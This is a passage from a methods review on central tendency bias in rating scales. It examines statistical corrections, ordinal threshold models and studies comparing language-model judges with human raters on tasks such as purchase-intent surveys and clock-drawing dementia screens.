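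Giving every item the average human score produces a mean squared error of S_h², so a method corrected to match the human mean and spread beats that constant only if r is above 0.5. Fitting a straight line that predicts the human scores from the method's scores avoids this problem. The fitted scores have a spread of r times the human spread, and their error on the items used for the fit is S_h²(1 − r²), which is never larger than the constant's. However, the line bunches a weak method's scores near the human average.

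The correction puts the scores on the panel's compressed scale, which makes the comparison with the panel fairer but the scores worse as estimates of quality. Essay G, for example, belongs at 7 but now has 5.13. The correction doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. If a course admits every essay that scores 5 or more, the panel admits F and G. The exact method wrongly admits E before the correction and wrongly rejects F after it.

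Correcting scores with two numbers also can't fix the shape of their distribution. Agrawal and colleagues counted an edit as successful on a criterion if its average score was at least 4.5. Even after the correction, the success rates for following instructions were 13 to 20 percentage points higher with the language model's scores than with human scores for all five editing programs. The correction made the averages match on the edits that people had rated, so the gap must come from the shape of the distributions or from the edits that nobody rated.

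Agrawal and colleagues also report that the language model matched people's overall result 74.7% of the time. People judged about 17% of edits successful overall. If the 74.7% counts verdicts of success or failure, a program that marked every edit as a failure would have matched people about 83% of the time.

### Standardising each rater

Researchers can also correct the human scores before averaging them. They usually convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. *ELQA* (2022), which had people rate answers to questions about English, does this because some raters may be more generous than others even when they agree on the ranking. *MCIQA-2K* (2026) does the same for ratings of colourised photographs and then averages the z-scores over raters.

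Suppose one reader gives the panel's ratings and another gives the exact positions. The second reader's scores vary 2.6 times as much, so they largely determine the order in a plain average. Standardising gives both sets a standard deviation of 1, but tied scores stay tied. The first reader's scores for essays A and B, for example, both become −1.32.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which compares ways to normalise scores, points out that standardising treats all raters as equally trustworthy. This is a strong assumption, because a rater's scores may have a narrow spread when the rater knows little. Suppose essays' latent positions have a variance of 4, and two readers combine their impressions of each essay with accurate expectations about the essays as a whole. If one reader's errors have a variance of 1 and the other's 16, their scores keep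 0.8 and 0.2 of an essay's distance from the centre. The plain average of their scores correlates with the latent positions at 0.87. The average of their z-scores correlates at only 0.80, because standardising gives more weight to the reader who knows less.

Standardising helps when two readers are equally knowledgeable and differ only in how much of the scale they use, but the gain can be small. If both readers' errors have a variance of 1 and one reader shrinks every distance to a third of its size, standardising raises the correlation from 0.93 to 0.94.

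Standardising also requires that the raters scored items of similar quality. If two accurate readers score different essays, one A, B and C and the other E, F and G, both get z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Essay C, which belongs at 3, then ends up above essay E, which belongs at 5. In *VTONQA* (2026), a collection of computer-generated pictures of people trying on clothes, each rater scored only some of the pictures, so standardising is safe there only if the raters' sets were about equally good.

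### Measuring the compression against known positions

Aston and colleagues estimate the compression directly, for experiments in which people point to where they think a sound or flash came from and the experimenters know the real location.

1. Fit a straight line that predicts the responses from the true positions. Its slope is an estimate of k.
2. Calculate the variance of the responses around that line.
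3. Divide this variance by the square of the slope.

The square appears because compression also shrinks random errors. If a person forms an impression t + e, where e is random error, and keeps a share k of its distance from the centre m, the response is m + k(t + e − m). The line then has slope k, and the scatter around it is ke, which has k² times the variance of e.

Aston and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary observers whose impressions have error variances of 4, 16 and 36 and who move every answer halfway to the centre. The variance of their raw errors is above 150 for all three, because most of it comes from the compression. The variances around the line are 1, 4 and 9, which are too small because compression also shrinks the scatter. Dividing them by 0.5² recovers the original 4, 16 and 36.

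The choice of precision measure affected the results of an experiment in which 68 children aged 7 to 10 located a target by sight, by sound or by both. The slopes were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.88 respectively. Aston and colleagues found that 78% of the children were more precise with both cues than with their better single cue when precision was measured by raw errors, 60% by scatter around the line, and 82% after the correction. The correction exaggerates any error that arises after the compression, such as from an unsteady hand, because it divides the variance from that error by k² too.

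With essays, a researcher could use a few anchors, which are essays whose positions are already known. Suppose A, D and G are known to belong at 1, 4 and 7. The panel gave them 3, 4 and 5, so the slope is a third. Undoing the compression means moving each rating three times as far from 4, which turns a 3 into a 1 and a 5 into a 7. The four other essays then provide a test that the correction has not already seen:

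| MAE on essays B, C, E and F | Exact method | Compressed, with mistakes | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the panel's ratings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Against the panel's ratings, expanded | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The exact method moves from last place to first. Its MAE is still 1, because no expansion can separate essays that the panel tied.

Another method's scores are a poor substitute for known positions, because random errors in the scores on the horizontal axis flatten the fitted line. Suppose the latent positions have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the method's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If a panel doesn't compress its ratings, regressing them on that method's scores would still give a slope of 0.69. Dividing by this slope would correct for compression that didn't occur.

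### Models with thresholds

All these corrections assume that the steps between options are equal, or at least that stretching the whole scale by one factor can correct them. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the spacing matters. Crowdworkers judged whether answers to questions about news articles were complete or were missing minor, major or all information, and explained why. Three experts then used the explanations and a scoring guide to convert 145 of these judgments to a 0–100 scale. The paper compares the experts' average scores with several ways of turning the four labels into numbers.

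With the labels at 100, 70, 30 and 0, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 10.1. With the labels at 100, 79, 51 and 0, the averages of GPT-4's scores using the same guide, it was 8.4. A third spacing, from GPT-4's scores without the guide, gave 18.6. Kendall's tau was 0.85 in all three cases because the order of the labels never changed.

Wadhwa and colleagues' main proposal was to have GPT-4 score each explanation separately. This can break ties, because the explanations contain information that the labels don't. The resulting scores had a tau of 0.45 with the experts' scores among answers labelled as missing minor information, but only 0.20 among those labelled as missing major information.

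Ordinal models estimate the spacing from the ratings themselves. Taylor and colleagues use a kind called a cumulative link mixed-effects model, which works as follows:

1. Every rating starts as an unseen value, which is the item's position plus the rater's tendency to score high or low plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Thresholds cut the line of possible values into regions, one for each option. A seven-point scale has six thresholds.
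3. The rater ticks the option whose region contains the value.

The probability of a rating above j is Φ(item + rater − τ(j)), where τ(j) is the threshold between options j and j + 1, and Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. A computer searches for the positions and thresholds that best fit all the ratings.

Taylor and colleagues applied this to an earlier study in which 677 people rated the visual similarity of 2,704 pairs of letters on a seven-point scale. The thresholds were 0.02, 0.84, 1.53, 2.08, 2.87 and 4.33, so the region for a 4 is only 0.55 wide, while the region for a 6 is 1.46 wide. A bias toward the middle option would have widened its region, so these raters tended to avoid it.

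The thresholds imply the following average ratings from a typical rater:

| Latent position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 2.87 | 4.20 | 5.38 | 6.21 |

The average rating rises by 1.33 between positions 1 and 2, but by only 0.17 between −2 and −1. The average ratings keep the pairs in order but make very dissimilar pairs look almost equally dissimilar.

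Taylor and colleagues gave the same items to simulated raters with five patterns of thresholds, one of which favoured the middle. Average ratings followed the items' true positions in a straight line only when the thresholds were evenly spaced, while the model's estimates came close to a straight line under all five patterns. Standardising each rater's scores first didn't remove the distortion, because z-scores still treat the steps between ratings as equal.

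They also randomly split the real ratings in half 100 times and estimated the positions from each half. Over most of the scale, the model's estimates agreed better between halves than the averages did. At the bottom, where nearly everyone ticked 1, the averages agreed better. Taylor and colleagues consider that agreement illusory, since ratings of 1 can hide real differences.

All these models gave every rater the same thresholds. Thresholds that differ between raters could correct for individual habits, including a preference for the middle. Taylor and colleagues recommend considering them but did not test them.

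### Severe raters and automated ones

The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners often use, is Jin and Eckes's model of rater centrality without the centrality weight. In this model, raters differ only in severity, which shifts all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount. The model therefore corrects for harsh raters but not for central raters of average severity.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose this statistical model for language models that score other language models' answers. They combined such scores with verdicts on pairs of answers, and corrected for the order of the answers, their length and GPT-4's preference for models from its own company. The corrected ranking had a tau of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of models in ten changed order. The true ranking is unknown, so this comparison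 can't show whether the corrected ranking is more accurate.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links human and automated scores through a framework called Bridge. It assumes that both depend on one latent score but have their own thresholds. The automated latent score is β times the human one, plus adjustments for features such as answer length.

1. Obtain the program's probability for every option, either directly or by asking it 50 times.
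2. Find the latent scores and thresholds that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Fit an ordinal model that predicts the human ratings from these latent scores.

Bridge uses the program's whole belief distribution, so it doesn't matter whether the program would have reported the mean or the mode. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it on six language models, fitting it with 20 to 320 human ratings. Even without the adjustments for features, it predicted other human ratings better than the programs' raw probabilities did. But Bridge is fitted to human ratings, so it will reproduce any compression in them.

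### Compression that everyone shares

An ordinal model measures distances in units of the raters' random error. Doubling the latent positions, the thresholds and the errors leaves every probability unchanged, so both sets of numbers fit the ratings equally well.

The panel's ratings of the seven essays, for example, have two possible explanations. The essays' true positions may range from 1 to 7, with the panel switching from a rating of 3 to 4 at 2.5 and from 4 to 5 at 5.5, which gives a compression factor of a third. Or they may range from 3 to 5, with switches at 3.5 and 4.5, which gives a factor of 1. If the raters' random errors are also three times as large in the first case, each rating has the same probability under both explanations, so collecting more ratings can't distinguish them. If the compression is linear, knowing the true positions of just essays A and G would show which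 explanation is right.

The correction also does not remove biases in what people perceive. Taylor and colleagues give the example of the Müller–Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. An ordinal model fitted to ratings of those lines would estimate how long they look rather than how long they are.

### Too little data, or the same data twice

A correction looks better on the ratings used to fit it than on new ones. Suppose a program gives random scores on a seven-point scale to 25 items, and a researcher replaces each score with the average human rating of the items that received it. If the program used all seven points, the corrected scores will on average explain 6/24, or 25%, of the variance in those human ratings. A straight-line correction would explain about 4%. On new items, neither would explain anything. Maia Polo and colleagues avoided this problem by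 testing Bridge on ratings not used in the fit.

Estimating a rater's thresholds takes a lot of data, and the raters who compress most provide the least information about theirs. If a rater never ticks 1, 2, 6 or 7, the ratings show only that the outer thresholds are far from the middle of the scale. Separate thresholds for each of the 677 people who compared letters would have meant estimating 4,062 thresholds, with about 20 ratings for each. Taylor and colleagues mention a method that describes a rater's thresholds with only two numbers, which would be more practical.

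Bridge's estimate of relative compression, β, is also its most fragile part. Maia Polo and colleagues simulated data with a true β of 1 and a curved link between the human and automated latent scores, although the model assumed a straight line. The estimate of β was off by 0.27 on average with moderate curvature and by 0.96 with stronger curvature, while the predicted probabilities of the human ratings were off by only 0.05 and 0.08. A model can therefore predict human ratings well while badly misestimating how much a program compresses its scores compared with people.

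## Studies in which the choice of measure mattered

In the seven-essay example, people compressed their scores toward the middle of the scale, while the best method did not. In several recent studies comparing computer programs with people, the programs' ratings stayed near the middle, and whether researchers noticed depended on the measure they used.

### Purchase intent

Companies often ask consumers how likely they would be to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could stand in for the consumers. They used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 American respondents in total. For each simulated consumer, they gave a model a real respondent's details, such as age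 and income, showed it the product concept and asked how that person would answer.

When the models had to reply with a single digit, they mostly chose 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. Most people had answered 4 or 5.

One of the two measures Maier and colleagues used was the similarity between the human and simulated distributions of answers. They took the share of answers at or below each scale point, found the largest gap between the human and simulated shares, and subtracted it from 1. The average similarity was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always answered 3 would also score 0.26 against a panel in which 74% of people answered 4 or 5.

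The second was whether the models put the products in the right order. They correlated the products' average human ratings with their average simulated ratings, then divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human panel. Both models reached about 80%, so the few 2s and 4s they gave went to roughly the right products.

Instructing the models to use the top of the scale more brought the distributions slightly closer to the human ones but made the order worse. Maier and colleagues' solution was to stop asking for numbers:

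1. The model writes a short statement about how likely the person would be to buy the product.
2. A second program, an embedding model, turns the statement into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The method compares this list with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. Each scale point gets a probability in proportion to how similar its reference statement is. The method averages these probabilities over six sets of reference statements.

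Each simulated consumer gives a belief distribution instead of one number. Maier and colleagues also tried having a second copy of the model read the statement and choose a rating.

| | Share of benchmark correlation, GPT-4o | Gemini | Similarity of distributions, GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 80% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Second copy rates the statement | 85% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
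| Text similarity | 90% | about 90% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The opposite problem appeared when they left out the respondents' details. Gemini then answered mostly 4 and 5, and the similarity rose to 0.91, higher than any figure in the table. Its product averages had the same mean and standard deviation as the human ones. But it reached only 50% of the benchmark correlation, compared with 92% when it had the details, so its answers contained much less information about which products people preferred.

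Absolute error would have been a poor measure here. The human averages for the 57 products had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so answering 4.0 for every product would give a mean absolute error of about 0.08. The direct ratings, which averaged close to 3, would be off by about a point. Even the better methods spread the products much further apart than people did, largely by scoring unattractive products lower, which would also raise their error. We can't tell whether the models exaggerated the differences or people understated them.

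The correlation benchmark, which Maier and colleagues call the maximum attainable correlation, is also only what a second human panel of the same size would achieve. A program can do better, as with pairs of essay raters. If two half-panels correlated at 0.5, a method without random error could reach 0.71 against either of them, or 141% of the benchmark. A result of 90% means the simulated panel was almost as good as another half-panel of people. That may not be hard to achieve, because half of a typical survey is about 80 people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 80 has a standard error of 0.11, which is as large as the spread between products.

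Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the text-similarity method on 69 written survey answers, each of which a person had rated from 1 to 5. The method matched the person's rating in about two thirds of cases, and its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.42 at best. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, rating the same answers directly, matched it 87% and 83% of the time. The text-similarity method was therefore worse at scoring individual answers, even though it best reproduced a panel's distribution. Both results can hold because errors in opposite directions cancel in a distribution but not in an MAE.

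In a further test with 345 cases, the errors of direct rating had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for text similarity. Vera Pichardo describes this as a fourfold compression of variance and treats it as a general property of language models. But a more accurate rater should also have a smaller error variance. Showing central tendency bias would require evidence that the ratings themselves varied too little.

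One comparison in the same paper does suggest a pull toward the middle. Two versions of the text-similarity method had the same MAE of 0.43, but the second was exactly right less often than the first (61% against 65%) and within one point of the right answer more often (96% against 91%). Vera Pichardo suggests that the second version kept closer to the centre of the scale. The share of scores within one point, which many studies report, can therefore favour methods that stay near the middle. On a 1-to-5 scale with equal numbers of items at each point, a method that always answers 3 is within one point 60% of the time.

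### Clock drawings

Doctors who suspect dementia sometimes ask a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. On a common scale, the drawing scores from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) compared several programs' scores with human scores on 597 drawings by Americans aged 65 or over. They chose about 100 drawings for each human score, so a program couldn't do well by always giving the most common score. Some programs were image-recognition models trained on scored drawings. Others were general-purpose language models, now a generation or more old, that received only the drawing and a description of the six scores.

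The last two columns of the table treat a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, as Zhang and colleagues did.

| | MAE | Within one point | Impaired drawings flagged | Unimpaired drawings cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

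GPT-5 had a clearly larger mean absolute error (MAE) than the best trained model but about the same share of scores within one point. The difference in MAE came mainly from the ends of the scale, where GPT-5's scores were compressed toward the middle relative to people's. Of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, GPT-5 scored 57 as 1. Of the 100 that people scored 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5.

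Rank correlations would hardly change if a program avoided the extreme scores. Suppose a program scored every drawing exactly as people did, except that it gave a 1 to every 0 and a 4 to every 5. With equal numbers of drawings at each score, its Spearman's rho with the human scores would be 0.97 and its tau-b 0.93. Every score would be within one point of the human score, and its MAE of 0.33 would be lower than that of any program in the table. But it would never score a clock as perfect or unrecognizable, which would mislead a doctor who uses the score to judge how severe the impairment is or to follow a patient over several years.

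These errors at the ends do not change screening results at the cut-off Zhang and colleagues use, although they argue that the errors harm screening. A 0 scored as 1 still counts as impaired, and a 5 scored as 4 still counts as unimpaired. Only errors that cross the line between 3 and 4 change a result, and rank agreement can hide these too. A program that scored every drawing one point too low, except for the 0s, would have a rho of 0.99. It would flag every impaired drawing, but also every drawing that people scored 4, so it would clear only half of the unimpaired ones. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude look much like this program. GPT-5.4's MAE is only 0.08 worse than GPT-5's, but it wrongly flags 55% of the unimpaired drawings, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

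The errors at the two ends of the scale may have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings that people scored 0 but to only 2 of those they scored 1. Its 0s were therefore nearly always right, but its threshold for giving them seems too strict, and loosening it would probably help. At the top of the scale, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people scored 4 and to 22 of those they scored 5. Zhang and colleagues read this as a reluctance to give 5s where they are deserved, since GPT-5 can clearly give them. But it gave 5s about equally often to both groups, so it may be unable to tell them apart. Stretching the scale can correct a pull towards the middle, which doesn't reverse the order of items, but it wouldn't fix this.

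Even a perfect rater would show some pull towards the centre if the human scorers made mistakes, because some drawings they gave the top score of 5 would deserve less and none could deserve more. The best trained model gives a rough baseline for this effect, although it had also learned the scorers' habits. It made errors towards the centre on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. When Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines to predict each program's scores from the human ones, GPT-5's slope was only 0.05 lower than the trained model's, so measuring compression by slope alone would have missed most of the difference.

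Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. With 30 scored example drawings, GPT-5's MAE fell to 0.56, about the same as the trained model's. Its accuracy on the 5s rose from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on the 0s only rose from 35% to 41%. They also removed all medical language, in case it was making GPT-5 cautious, but the MAE rose to 0.82 and accuracy on the 5s fell to 5%. GPT-5 showed the same bias towards the centre on 386 drawings from Thailand.

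### The same error with different agreement

How much items differ can matter as much as a program's errors. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, twelve graduate students and six language models scored 25 items from each of six collections. The table compares the students' average with the models' average on a 0-to-5 scale for four of the collections. The error is the mean absolute error (MAE) divided by the length of the scale.

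| Items | Error | Absolute-agreement intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.102 | 0.91 |
| Moral choices | 0.095 | 0.89 |
| Summaries | 0.100 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.085 | 0.52 |

The models had the lowest absolute error on chatbot answers, where agreement was also lowest. Errors on summaries and sentence pairs were nearly identical, but agreement was very different, probably because the summaries' scores varied less. If the errors had a similar shape in both collections, the agreement figures imply that the summaries' scores had only about a quarter of the variance of the sentence pairs' scores. The summaries may have been similar in quality to one another, or the raters may have compressed their scores. The figures are also imprecise because each collection had 25 items.

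A signed average error, which shows whether a program scores too high or too low overall, can be even more misleading. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared language models with two older programs, VADER and TextBlob, which use word lists and rules to judge a sentence's sentiment. On a 1-to-7 scale, the older programs' signed errors averaged 0.05 and 0.02 points in size, compared with 0.07 for the language models. The older programs' signed errors were small because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but their scores for individual sentences were further from the human scores. Giving every sentence the average human score would produce a signed error of zero.

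The same paper's 0.5-point limit on MAE can also mislead. When the language models rated how toxic sentences were, 83% of the set-ups exceeded the limit, compared with 3% for sentiment. Yet the toxicity set-ups' Krippendorff's alpha with the average human rating was between 0.91 and 0.94 on average, depending on how detailed the prompt was. The human raters' alpha with each other was 0.68. Applying the limit would have excluded most of the toxicity set-ups, although they agreed closely with the average human rating.

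### Mean against mode in automated judges

A language model that scores text produces a probability for every possible score before it gives one. Researchers can therefore use either the most probable score (the mode) or the probability-weighted average (the mean), a choice they don't have with a person who ticks a box. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two by having four models judge pairs of chatbot answers and checking whether each model favored the answer that people preferred. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, data sets and prompts.

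Ties explain most of the difference. In one example, a model's most probable score was 5 for both answers, so they tied on the mode, but the first had a higher mean (3.84 versus 3.31). The table gives results for models that scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy with the mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
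| Pairs that the mode tied | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

When both answers in a pair had the same mode, the mode scored half a point, while GPT-4o's mean scored 0.72 on average. These ties occurred in 17% of pairs and accounted for 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points by which the mean outperformed the mode. For Llama, ties accounted for 6.7 of 7.1 points. On the remaining pairs, the mode was about as accurate as the mean.

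Wang and colleagues also had the models score from 1 to 99. When they rounded the mean to a whole number, this finer scale reduced GPT-4o's ties from 16% of pairs to 3% and slightly improved its accuracy on RewardBench. The unrounded mean didn't improve, and GPT-4o's modes still tied 20% of pairs. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before scoring often made the mean less accurate, apparently because it narrowed the model's belief distributions and moved the mean closer to the mode.

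These results don't show that human raters report an average, and nobody knows whether a model's probabilities resemble a person's uncertainty. People also have to round when they answer a Likert item, and rounding removed much of the mean's advantage on the 9-point scale. For GPT-4o, the rounded mean beat the mode on RewardBench (85.2% against 84.0%) but not on MT-Bench, the other data set (80.2% against 80.5%).

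Wang and colleagues' study shows that raters lose information by reporting only the most probable score, which leaves out how sure they are. The probability-weighted mean usually compresses the scores more, so it can have a larger absolute error while containing more information about order. The study's accuracy measure can't penalize compression, because it counts only which answer scored higher. The human judgments used for comparison were also free of central tendency bias, since people had chosen between two answers and couldn't favor the middle of a scale.

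### When machine ratings of performance stop bunching

Rilke and Sliwka found that human supervisors moved their ratings towards the workers' average. They also gave GPT-5-mini three rating tasks, which differed in how much information about the right answer was available to it.

In the first task, the program rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". It gave about 60% the middle rating, "meets expectations", and almost nobody the lowest. The correct ratings are unknown, so Rilke and Sliwka could not calculate absolute error or correlation. They therefore changed the scale so that each rating stood for a fifth of the executives. Correct ratings would then put 20% at each level, but the program gave only 0.2% the lowest rating and 3.4% the second lowest. When it rated five executives at a time,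 it gave 0.8% the lowest rating.

Uncertainty could explain part of this. A rater who reports the mean of an uncertain belief needs strong evidence to give a 1, and the program may not have had such evidence about most executives. But the same uncertainty would also lead a rater with calibrated beliefs to avoid the top rating, and the program gave high ratings far more often than low ones.

In the second task, the model rated job applications that another copy of it had written at one of five set quality levels. The ratings rose by about 0.73 points for each level, so they followed intended quality closely, but they were too generous. Applications written to be in the bottom fifth mostly got a 2 or 3. The average gap between rating and intended quality was about 0.75 points when the model rated one application at a time and about 0.51 when it rated five together. However, the intended levels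 are not the applications' true quality, and the same gap would appear if the model had failed to write really bad applications.

In the third task, the typing experiment, the program, like the supervisors, received one page of each worker's results and a summary of everyone's. With the "meets expectations" scale, 56.5% of its ratings were still in the middle, even though it had the information it needed to spread them out. With the scale that divided workers into fifths, its ratings were no longer bunched or overly generous, even though it rated one worker at a time. The program therefore stopped bunching its ratings when it had both the distribution of results and a definition of each rating.

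The typing task also allowed ratings to be compared with true performance on a 0-to-100 scale. For a worker whose page result was 10 points away from their true performance, the fitted error was about 17 points for human supervisors and 8 for the program. The program was more accurate even though it compressed its ratings slightly more than the supervisors. Correlation also favored the program, since the page result explained 99% of the variation in its ratings, far more than in the supervisors'. The two kinds of measure agree because the standard was an objective count. If Rilke and Sliwka had used individual supervisors' ratings as reference scores, the program's error would have included all of the supervisors' disagreements.

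### Ratings against comparisons and rankings

One way to avoid central tendency bias is to ask people which of two things is better instead of having them rate each on a scale. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, tested this with captions for photographs. They trained one program on average human ratings of about 10,000 captions, and another on the same number of comparisons between captions. The two programs ordered new captions almost equally well, with a Kendall's tau against human ratings of 0.81 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Pearson's r differed more (0.91 against 0.87), as might be expected, because comparisons don't show how far apart two captions are.

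Minni and colleagues created the comparisons from the ratings, by checking which of two captions had the higher average, so their result doesn't show that asking people for comparisons works as well as asking for ratings. Compression in the ratings would leave these comparisons unchanged, apart from ties, but mistakes in the order of the ratings would carry over. The test also used ratings as its standard, which favors the program trained on ratings.

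They then had eight people do three tasks with ten questions each. The participants rated captions from 1 to 5, chose which of two captions for different photographs fitted its own photograph better, and chose the better of two captions for the same photograph. To compare the tasks, Minni and colleagues turned each person's ratings into comparisons, leaving out pairs of captions that the person had scored the same.

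| | Rating, turned into comparisons | Different photographs | Same photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two people | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Average agreement with the earlier ratings | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Seconds per question | 10.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Average gap between the two captions, in points | 1.39 before leaving out ties | 2.57 | 1.16 |

Minni and colleagues concluded that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, but the tasks weren't equally hard. In the task with different photographs, the two captions differed by an average of 2.57 points in the earlier ratings, which made most of the choices obvious. The gap for the rated captions, calculated from the scores they list, is only 1.39. The task with the same photograph had a smaller gap and still produced more agreement than the ratings did. This is better evidence for comparisons, but it comes from ten questions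 and eight people.

Other differences favored the ratings. Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest pairs. One participant gave only 1s and 5s, which tied 24 of the 45 possible pairs, so this person's agreement figures cover only the other 21. Rating ten captions took about 100 seconds and gave up to 45 comparisons, while ten direct comparisons took about 95 seconds.

The participants' average ratings had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.525 against the earlier ratings and a correlation of 0.93. Most of the error came from severity, since the participants scored captions 0.42 points lower on average. Adding 0.42 to each of their averages reduces the MAE to about 0.37. Their averages were slightly more spread out than the earlier ones, so if either group compressed its ratings more, it was the earlier raters.

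Sung and Wu (2018), in *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*, tried to combine rating and ranking. Their respondents drag several items onto one line, so each item gets a position and the positions also give a ranking. In their study, 1,749 ninth-grade students judged 54 occupations this way, six at a time, and also rated each one on a five-point scale. The occupations belonged to six types of career interest, such as artistic or social.

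| | Shared line | Five-point scale | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha for the six interests | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Variation that six factors explain | 55.8% | 53.0% | 44.2% |
| Average time | 920 seconds | 461 seconds | |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a person answers questions on the same topic. The shared line had the highest alpha, but it took twice as long as the five-point questions. For one interest, alpha was 0.83 with the five-point questions and 0.85 with the shared line. If the students had used the extra time to answer twice as many five-point questions of the same quality, the 0.83 would have risen to about 0.91, according to a standard formula for how alpha changes with questionnaire length. Sung and Wu also compared the shared line with a slider for one occupation at a time, and the slider was slightly more consistent and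 took less time.

A student who rates everything generously does so for every artistic occupation, which makes the answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Ranks remove the effect of this habit because the six ranks always add up to 21, so part of their lower alpha may come from removing bias. But ranks also remove real differences, because a student who would enjoy all six jobs and one who would hate them all can give the same ranks. In a simulation by Sung and Wu, two pairs of interests with a true correlation of 0.30 had correlations of −0.13 and −0.23 when calculated from ranks.

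In their simulations, central tendency also lowered alpha on a coarse scale. A three-point scale with four questions for each interest had an alpha between 0.64 and 0.75. When they moved the thresholds outwards so that more answers fell in the middle option, alpha dropped to between 0.48 and 0.64.

Neither study could tell which format gives the truest picture, since neither had an independent standard. A fair comparison between ratings, comparisons and rankings would need:

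- **The same items in every format**, or at least pairs with equally large differences.
- **The same amount of raters' time**, with random assignment to formats, so that nobody's answers in one format influence the next.
- **The same treatment of ties.** If a rater ties two items, that pair should count as half right instead of dropping out.
- **A standard that comes from none of the formats**, such as a physical measurement.
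- **Separate results for order and distance**, because comparisons may win on the first and ratings on the second.

Arrays of dots would meet the fourth condition. One group could estimate the number of dots in each array, a second could rate the arrays from 1 to 7, and a third could say which of two arrays has more dots. A researcher could then estimate each array's position from each group's answers and compare these estimates with the actual counts. The result might not carry over to essays, where people may disagree about what they are judging.
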